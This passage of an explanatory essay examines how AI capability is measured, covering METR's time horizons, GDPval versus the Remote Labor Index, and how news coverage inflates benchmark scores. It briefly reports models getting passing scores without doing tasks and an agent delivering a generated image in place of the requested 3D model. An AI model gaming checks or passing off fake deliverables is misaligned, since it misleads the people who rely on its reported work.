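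METR released longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the figure for GPT-6 Astra to this update, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR solved the shortage of long tasks partly by replacing the measured times that made the original measure concrete.

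### How people misread the hours

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were in many ways "reading too much into the graph", according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

One mistake is to treat the horizon as a measure of overall quality. METR found that the length of the tasks doubles, but Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. If the horizon in the invented example doubled from 4 to 8 hours with the same slope, success on one-hour tasks would rise from 77% to 86%. Someone who used the model only for such tasks would see fewer failures but probably wouldn't call it twice as good.

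The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. Some people take them to be how long a model can work by itself, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked four times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in ten hours.

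Faisal's headline, about "a Week's Worth of Human Work", could lead readers to a third mistake, which is to think that an employer could hand the model a week's work. The week is presumably METR's usual figure, the 50% horizon, but Faisal doesn't mention that the model would fail half the time on tasks that long.

A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each one. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it always solved could rely on it for those, but the time horizon doesn't identify them.

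A 50% success rate can be enough for someone who reviews every result, but a company that sends the output straight to customers may need 95% or more, according to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from Gary Marcus's newsletter. In the invented example, the model reaches 95% only on tasks that take people about eight minutes.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the most consequential misreading of the time horizon is to apply it to every job. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelance contractors, who don't know the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work, even a programmer's. That day may also include talking to colleagues and producing work that no program can score.

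### Messier work and other fields

METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Similarly, its study of SWE-bench patches found that many passed the tests but not a maintainer's review.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons also grew exponentially in these fields, but from very different levels. The data were weaker than for software because METR used less detailed results from other benchmarks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of days in one field and minutes in another.

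METR tested judgment directly in its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below". There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

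The same week, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' tasks, in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, far below a work week. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, which the average doesn't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

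In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), author and investor Ramez Naam estimates 80% horizons from the companies' internal data. He gets 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extending METR's chart to the same models gives about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research.

The direction of this gap is convincing, but its size is uncertain. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, not by running METR's tasks on those models. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which matters a great deal at the 80% success threshold.

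Suppose that 15% of a company's tasks fail for some reason unrelated to length, such as a missing password. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model in the invented example would have to solve 94% of the others. It can do that only on tasks that take people less than about 10 minutes, so its 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to about 10. Its 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, from 4 hours to about 2 hours 40 minutes. Some of Naam's gap could therefore come from obstacles that would stop a person too.

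*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, and this result doesn't depend on any curve.

### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it, and these have errors in both directions. METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals would need in their daily work, because someone who already knows a project can skip the hours a newcomer spends learning it. A model with a four-hour horizon might therefore manage only tasks that an experienced employee finishes in less than four hours.

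METR's average leaves out people who failed. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours, though the typical person would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with failed attempts included, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If METR's times were all off by as much as individual people differ, horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

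The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are 50% too long, every horizon is also 50% too long, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The error distorts the trend only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, whose quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for most professionals. The latest horizons would then be too low, and the real trend would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

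In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a very small, biased sample of its own peers. He acknowledges that METR has been open about the first problem but thinks it has been less open about the second. A biased sample matters most to someone who wants to translate a horizon into wages or jobs, since other workers might take much more or less time.

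The automatic scoring can also be wrong. Models sometimes find ways to get a passing score without doing the task, so METR searches the runs for signs of this and has several people review the suspicious ones. The opposite error also occurs. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost credit for following their instructions, because they aimed for the score the task had told them to reach.

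### Whether hours are a natural unit

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of a particular set of tasks that a model completes. A rise from 30% to 50% may be a large advance or a small one, depending on how many tasks of medium difficulty the builders happened to include. METR's score is in hours, which have a meaning outside the test. This makes the score easier to understand and lets METR replace its tasks without starting a new scale. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the enlarged task set, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, according to its announcement of the new version.

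METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length lowers a model's log odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for models than two-minute ones.

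A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The flat stretch covers nearly four doublings, which would take more than two years at the long-run rate of seven months each. Some of the chart's early growth may therefore reflect fairly small gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and today's leading models are far beyond the flat stretch. Their alternative curve predicted success better than METR's on tasks left out of the fitting.

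Epoch AI's index avoids the problem by not using human time. That lets it cover more kinds of ability, but readers can't picture what one more point means.

The long trend is still useful for making predictions that can be checked later. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the average pace since 2019 would put the best horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. If Astra's work week means 40 hours, it reached the top of that range more than a month before the year ended. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks after her forecast, but the old trend did not exaggerate how fast this score would rise.

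Extending it further is also difficult because all the tasks in METR's original set are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. METR warns that reasonable people could choose different tasks to represent such work and get quite different trends. Timing several professionals on a three-month project would also take at least three months, and the best model's horizon would nearly double in that time if the latest doubling time held.

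## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests of paid work

METR's time horizon comes mostly from software tasks. Two tests published a few weeks apart in autumn 2025 covered a much wider range of paid work, and their results seemed to contradict each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

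Although a different model came first on each test, the gap in scores remains when the same model takes both. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval and the stage plot

OpenAI named GDPval after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. The 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, software developers, registered nurses and concierges.

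Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. People reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks, and the first results cover only those 220.

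One public task asks for a stage plot, a diagram that shows a venue's crew where a band's members and equipment go. According to the excerpt of the request that Artificial Analysis reproduces, the plot can leave out extra microphones for instruments and drums because each venue's sound engineers will handle them. An expert in the same occupation sees the request and two unlabeled plots, one by a professional and one by a model, and decides which is better or calls a tie. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's work. If a model won three of those nine comparisons and tied one, its result on the stage plot would be 44%, counting both wins and ties.

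GDPval's comparisons took experts over an hour each on average, and experts could reward style and layout as well as accuracy. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Layout may have mattered a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, the top model, won 46% of comparisons when the work was a PDF but 14% when it was plain text. Plain-text tasks come from different kinds of work, though, so layout does not explain the whole difference.

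### The Remote Labor Index and the bathroom

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid for. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, a site where clients advertise projects, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The final 240 projects include video animation, architecture, product design and computer games. The researchers keep all but ten private.

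In one project, a client wants a redesigned bathroom and new furniture layouts for an apartment. The client supplies an official floor plan, photos and measurements. The client asks for three bathroom designs with realistic images of each, the 3D files used to make the images, six furniture layouts, and separate plans for lighting, electrical equipment and floor finishes.

Three evaluators vote on each AI attempt. They study the brief and the professional's work, then open the AI's files. The attempt passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does and a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluation took an average of 11 minutes in 2025, because many attempts had obvious faults. For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

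GPT-5.5 later attempted the bathroom project and delivered an attractive picture of the room. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude shape with no surface detail. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed this. Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model, but a client wouldn't have accepted its work either.

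The index's evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but the higher rate is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' other checks are better evidence. They reviewed every pass themselves and found no mistaken failures in a random sample of 50 projects. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the best agent's true score could have been several points above 2.5%.

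### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly past freelance projects, in 23 categories |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Typical output | One document, spreadsheet or slide deck | Videos, 3D models, designs, games and audio |
| Context | Full instructions and files | Full instructions and files |
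| Standard for success | Experts like it at least as much as a professional's work | A client would accept it in place of a professional's work |
| Work left out | Physical work, work with other people | Physical work, work with clients or teams, most writing and legal work |

The index's projects take people longer than GDPval's tasks, but this probably explains little of the gap in scores. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. According to the Center for AI Safety, success on the index did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The Center therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon from the index.

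The amount of context doesn't explain the gap either. Both tests supply everything a professional would need, and the index's agents were told not to ask questions. Context does affect scores, though. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files.

The gap is more surprising because GDPval's standard for success is stricter in one way. A usable report loses on GDPval if the professional's is better, while slightly weaker work can pass on the index if a client would accept it. OpenAI had other experts rate GPT-5's losing work. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, preferred 23% to the professional's work, and found most of the rest acceptable but weaker. Counting all the acceptable work as a success would raise GPT-5's score from 39% to about 82%.

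The remaining differences between the tests are the kind of work and the number of parts. A GDPval task usually calls for one file, while the apartment project needs more than 25, in formats that models handled poorly in 2025. An agent could write a good lighting plan and still fail because of the bathroom images. The agents also had trouble checking work that has to be seen or heard. The researchers found that 46% of the agents' attempts were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some attempts having more than one of these problems.

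The choice of projects also lowered the index's score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI could do. If a fifth of a market's projects were writing, an agent that succeeded at 80% of those and 2.5% of the rest would have an overall success rate of 18%.

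The researchers say their mix of projects is much closer to real freelance work than that of earlier tests. But they compared the mix with Upwork's list of categories, not with the number of jobs in each, and they acknowledge that the jobs lean more toward software.

### Later results

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |
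| GPT-6 Astra | – | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | – | 41.3% |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* contains the most recent GDPval comparisons with professionals, and also reports 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as successes. The 39.0% for GPT-5 may count only wins, since Patwardhan and colleagues define it as a win rate, but ties are unlikely to account for a rise of 46 points.

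OpenAI has an interest in the results of GDPval, its own test. It reported in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that it gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see if its GDPval score would improve, and the score rose. That training may have made the model more useful at similar work, but it also shows that a developer can raise the score by training for it.

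Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. A panel of AI judges compares different models' work, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into ratings like those on Arena. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1,600, so Opus 5.5's rating doesn't directly show how it compares with a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the scale in September, so earlier ratings aren't comparable with later ones.

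AI judges may be good enough to rank models but not to measure how much of the work the models can do. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To notice the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work the agents do badly.

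The Remote Labor Index results for the three newest models in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Scale AI normally runs the index's human evaluations, but Anthropic's table doesn't list who graded these. A score of 41.3% means 99 of 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 48%. Chance therefore can't explain Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5.

Better harnesses explain part of the rise since 2025. The first agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and one harness had a default time limit of an hour. When Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, the Center allowed it up to 24 hours and $150 per project and gave it more than 30 professional programs. The Center had also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center compared these results with older models' scores from weaker setups, so the comparison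 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic's table lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the model just before Fable 5.2. If Anthropic tested both the same way, most of the latest jump came from the model.

### Which score was the better guide

The best score on the Remote Labor Index is now close to the best GDPval score from 14 months earlier. Reading GDPval as a sign that AI would soon complete whole projects was more accurate than treating the 2.5% score as a lasting limit.

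But GDPval was a poor guide to when this would happen. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the index's projects. A design firm that relied on the GDPval score in spring 2026 would have had to redo nearly all of the model's work. GPT-5's 39% on GDPval also wasn't evidence that its 1.7% on the index was wrong, because the models that later did well on the index were newer and had more time and money.

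A score near zero on the Remote Labor Index hides improvement, because a video that is almost good enough gets the same zero as an empty file, so a low score is not evidence of slow progress. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' failed attempts with each other. Newer models were already doing steadily better in these comparisons in 2025, although all of them failed at least 97% of the projects. The 2.5% score was a reasonable measure of what agents could do unaided at the time, but the comparisons were a better guide to what would happen next.

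### Doing tasks and holding a job

Coverage of both tests turned their scores into claims about jobs. Axios reported on GDPval under the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), and Briefly under *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*. Scale AI itself introduced the Remote Labor Index with the question "Can AI actually automate jobs?" The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks", and The Decoder reported after the 2026 update that they "can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs" at professional quality. Both reports treat the index's 240 projects as a fair sample of all remote or freelance work, although the index leaves out much of it.

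The researchers were more careful about what their results could show. OpenAI wrote in its GDPval announcement that most jobs involve more than "a collection of tasks that can be written down". Mazeika and colleagues warned that an AI with a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the test excluded.

GDPval's nursing tasks cover only part of a nurse's job. OpenAI counted an occupation as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. Registered nursing met that threshold, so GDPval includes nursing tasks that someone can do at a computer. A model that writes an excellent care plan hasn't shown that it can notice a patient getting worse or calm a frightened family. The public set as a whole covers only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted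 in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

GDPval starts after someone has decided what work to produce. OpenAI points out that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before knowing whether a brief is the right thing to write. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which are closer to a complete piece of business because a client wanted the result and usually paid for it. But it doesn't test finding the client, agreeing on what the client wants or responding to complaints about the first draft, which freelancers also have to do.

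Checking the work takes time too. OpenAI's announcement described models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, and the claim became the headline of Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper*. OpenAI had added that this left out human oversight and the work of fitting AI into a workplace. Its paper estimates the effect of some of that work. If an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the average time is

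M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the expert needs alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, w was 39% and H was 404. The total is 360 minutes, so the expert is 1.12 times as fast as before, not 90 times, which is the ratio of H to M. Letting the expert try the model repeatedly raises this to 1.39. GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons, would have slowed the expert down.

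A better model would save more time, but the expert would still have to review its work. Even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, checking it would have taken 109 minutes, so the expert would have been only 3.6 times as fast. The saving is smaller across a whole job. Someone who spends half the week on tasks like these and does them 1.39 times as fast saves about 14% of the week.

The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, since an expert could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. When GPT-5's work lost the comparison, experts rated it catastrophic about 3% of the time, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. These failures were nearly 2% of everything it produced, and an employer would have to decide who is responsible for catching them.

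## How news coverage turns a score into a claim about a profession

The Decoder's statement about freelance jobs was broader than the score behind it. A claim can broaden like this at several points. Researchers publish a score and explain how they got it, a company puts the score in an announcement, reporters write from the announcement, and an editor fits the story into a headline. The phrase "PhD-level", for example, first described exam questions and later a model.

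### "PhD-level", from questions to experts

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its o1 model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. The comparison was reasonable. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer questions from GPQA Diamond, the same subset it gave the model. This was fairer than using the 65% that experts had scored on the unfiltered questions. OpenAI's experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe*.

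The announcement also included a warning. The result did not mean that o1 was "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that it was better at some problems a PhD holder should be able to solve. An appendix gives the scores:

| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, one try | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All subjects, majority of 64 tries | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Physics, one try | 89.4% | 92.8% |
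| Biology, one try | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry, one try | 59.9% | 64.7% |

o1's physics score raised its average a lot. Its chemistry score was below the experts' average across all subjects. Without the experts' scores in each subject, these figures can't show whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry.

OpenAI tested o1 with the maximum amount of computing, but customers that day got only o1-preview. On a single try, the preview model led the experts by three or four points. Its score has a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 79%, so chance could explain that lead. The interval for o1 runs from about 71% to 83%, and its lower end is just above the experts' score. But the experts' score is uncertain too, and the text of the announcement doesn't include the number of experts who took the test.

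The news report gave both the model's score and the experts', so readers could see how small the lead was. It put o1 at 78% overall and 93% in physics. The 78% matches o1's score by majority vote over 64 tries, while the 93% matches its score on a single try, so the report seems to have mixed two scoring methods. This makes little difference here, because o1 scored about the same under both.

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the phrase "PhD level" no longer referred to a benchmark. Before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman told journalists that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first model that "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch event, he compared it to "a legitimate PhD-level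 expert in anything", as Pique Newsmagazine's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* reports.

Altman was describing an impression, which a benchmark can't confirm or refute. OpenAI also published scores, and Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) mentions a test on which GPT-5 outperformed other OpenAI models at tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and engineering. That result is evidence of progress, but it doesn't compare the model with lawyers or engineers. OpenAI's comparison with professionals, GDPval, didn't come out until that autumn.

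The BBC's headline attributed the "PhD level" claim to OpenAI, and its article included the views of Carissa Véliz, from the Institute for Ethics in AI. Other outlets were less careful in their headlines, including Fox Business (*OpenAI GPT‑5 is here*) and Quartz (*OpenAI launches GPT-5 with 'PhD-level' intelligence and aggressive pricing*).

| Step | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of OpenAI's o1 post | o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on a science benchmark | The number of experts, the computing used, the uncertainty and OpenAI's own warning |
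| Altman on GPT-5 | "like having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket" | Any benchmark or limit on the subjects |
| Fox Business headline | Company unveils "PhD-level experts in your pocket" | The words "like having" |
| Quartz headline | OpenAI launches GPT-5 with "PhD-level" intelligence | Who said so |

Models have since far surpassed OpenAI's experts on this test, but earning a PhD takes years of original research, which no multiple-choice test measures.

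### Where exaggeration starts

The best evidence on this question comes from health news. In a 2014 study in the BMJ, a medical journal, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared health research papers with British universities' press releases about them and the resulting news stories. Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, and news stories were more likely to exaggerate when the press release did.

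The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. It also looked at universities' press releases about health research. AI companies have a stronger motive to exaggerate because they want to sell the products they describe, but the study doesn't show that they exaggerate more than universities do.

We found no study that measures how news outlets report AI benchmark scores or how readers understand them. The closest is an experiment on human-like wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which analyzed 815 responses from people who had read different descriptions of AI systems. It could help explain how readers react to a phrase like "talking to an expert", but it didn't test whether they know what a score of 78% means.

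Researchers could study benchmark stories much as they have studied health news. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tests exaggeration-detection software on press releases paired with summaries of the papers they describe. A similar collection of benchmark papers, company posts and news stories would show how often writers drop a limitation or a comparison group at each step.

### Company sources in AI news

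Researchers have studied AI news in general more closely. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analyzed eight months of 2018 coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

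Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found an even larger share in New York Times articles from January to March 2024, where 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. She also noticed that the newspaper tended to call industry insiders "experts" while presenting academics and campaigners as skeptics. She doesn't state how many articles she analyzed, so the precision of the 67% is unclear.

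The most detailed study, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. It compared the articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product being discussed, as its developers, sellers or university researchers.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
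|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, plus others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference is large, but the choice of sources may not have caused it. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one investigating surveillance will look for critics. Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy, since an enthusiastic story can report a score correctly and a critical one can get it wrong.

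Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, look at accuracy more directly. The two Princeton computer scientists drew their list from more than 50 stories in five publications, as AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* explains. Six of the pitfalls are especially relevant to benchmarks:

- comparing AI tools with human skills when the tool does only a narrow part of the work
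- misreporting what a study found
- treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral
- repeating terms from publicity material
- putting limitations at the end or giving them little space
- reporting performance numbers without uncertainty or caveats

CNN ran a story under the headline "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease", but the research review it described had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. Near the end, CNN quoted an expert who considered the poor standard of evaluation the real story. A Bloomberg article gave a crime-prediction program's "90% accuracy" without explaining what the program got right 90% of the time.

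Kapoor and Narayanan did not draw a random sample, so their list doesn't show how common these mistakes are. It also dates from two months before ChatGPT's release, and their objection that AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings is less true of today's models. Comparisons with human skills can be useful if the story explains which people did which tasks under what conditions, as GDPval's researchers did.

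### Pressure on companies and newsrooms

A company announcing a model has to show that the model beats its competitors, and the company chooses the comparison. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan gives an example from 2024. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested.

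OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, then compared its score with scores rivals had obtained without that help. GPT-4o scored 88.7% this way and 87.2% under the rivals' conditions, while Opus scored 86.8%. Comparing the two models under the same conditions reduces GPT-4o's lead from 1.9 points to 0.4.

Chan, who researches model evaluations, doesn't assume that companies mean to deceive. OpenAI sometimes updated its models without publishing new scores, which made it hard for competitors to find the right figures. Anthropic's comparison was outdated, but Chan still found Claude 3 slightly better than the GPT-4 models in his own use.

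The choice of benchmark also matters. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. The same article reports that OpenAI's launch included misleading graphs of GPT-5's performance.

Reporters have little time to check any of this. Altman's briefing let them prepare stories for launch day, but a briefing doesn't supply independent scores. Outside checks can take months, as they did for GPT-4's bar exam percentile and o3's FrontierMath score.

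By then, many newsrooms have moved on. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, says follow-up reporting is missing, for example on whether a product worked. She blames the constant stream of announcements and newsrooms' limited money, and says a story can suffer from being even a day late.

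Technology reporters in Brazil face similar pressures. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) cites an analysis of five technology sites that each published an average of 50 articles a day, partly to attract search traffic. Reporters under this kind of pressure rely on material from public relations agencies and repeat its claims. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, makes the same complaint in Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*: "Reporters tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said."

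### Stories that dismiss real progress

AI coverage is not always too positive. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles describing AI as a disappointment outnumbered those making grand promises, though most articles did neither. The promises were usually only a sentence or two long and came from people with a stake in the product. In more than half of the articles, reporters or their sources mentioned AI's shortcomings.

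The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found newspaper reporting on AI in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil was more critical than people had assumed. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American coverage leans more toward cautionary stories than coverage in other regions.

Many of the limitations reporters described in 2021 and 2022 were real, but a reader who concluded that AI had stalled would have been surprised by ChatGPT a few months later. These studies don't identify stories that dismissed progress because one benchmark was faulty, and no clear example has turned up. But a reporter could easily make that mistake. One who learned of the errors in FrontierMath, for example, might have concluded that models' high scores were meaningless, when the errors had made those scores too low.

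*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in arguing that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public into seeing AI as increasingly human-like and make the technology seem too complicated for journalists and other outsiders to understand. Its warning about companies' commercial motives is fair, and "PhD-level" is a good example of the humanizing language it criticizes. But high scores on FrontierMath, at least, turned out to reflect real progress.

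A company can also understate a model's abilities. Chan describes an OpenAI experiment that tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the work into five stages, and experts with access to GPT-4 did better at every stage. But OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect, because it treated the stages as separate tests and set a stricter threshold for each one. Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task and that the combined improvement was significant. A news story that accurately repeated OpenAI's conclusion could still have led readers to underestimate the risk.

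Two opposite headlines can both rest on correct scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that reports comparing AI with human ability contradict each other partly because they use different tasks and compare AI with different groups of people. GPT-5's very different scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index illustrate how much the tasks matter.

### Tests for newsrooms' own work

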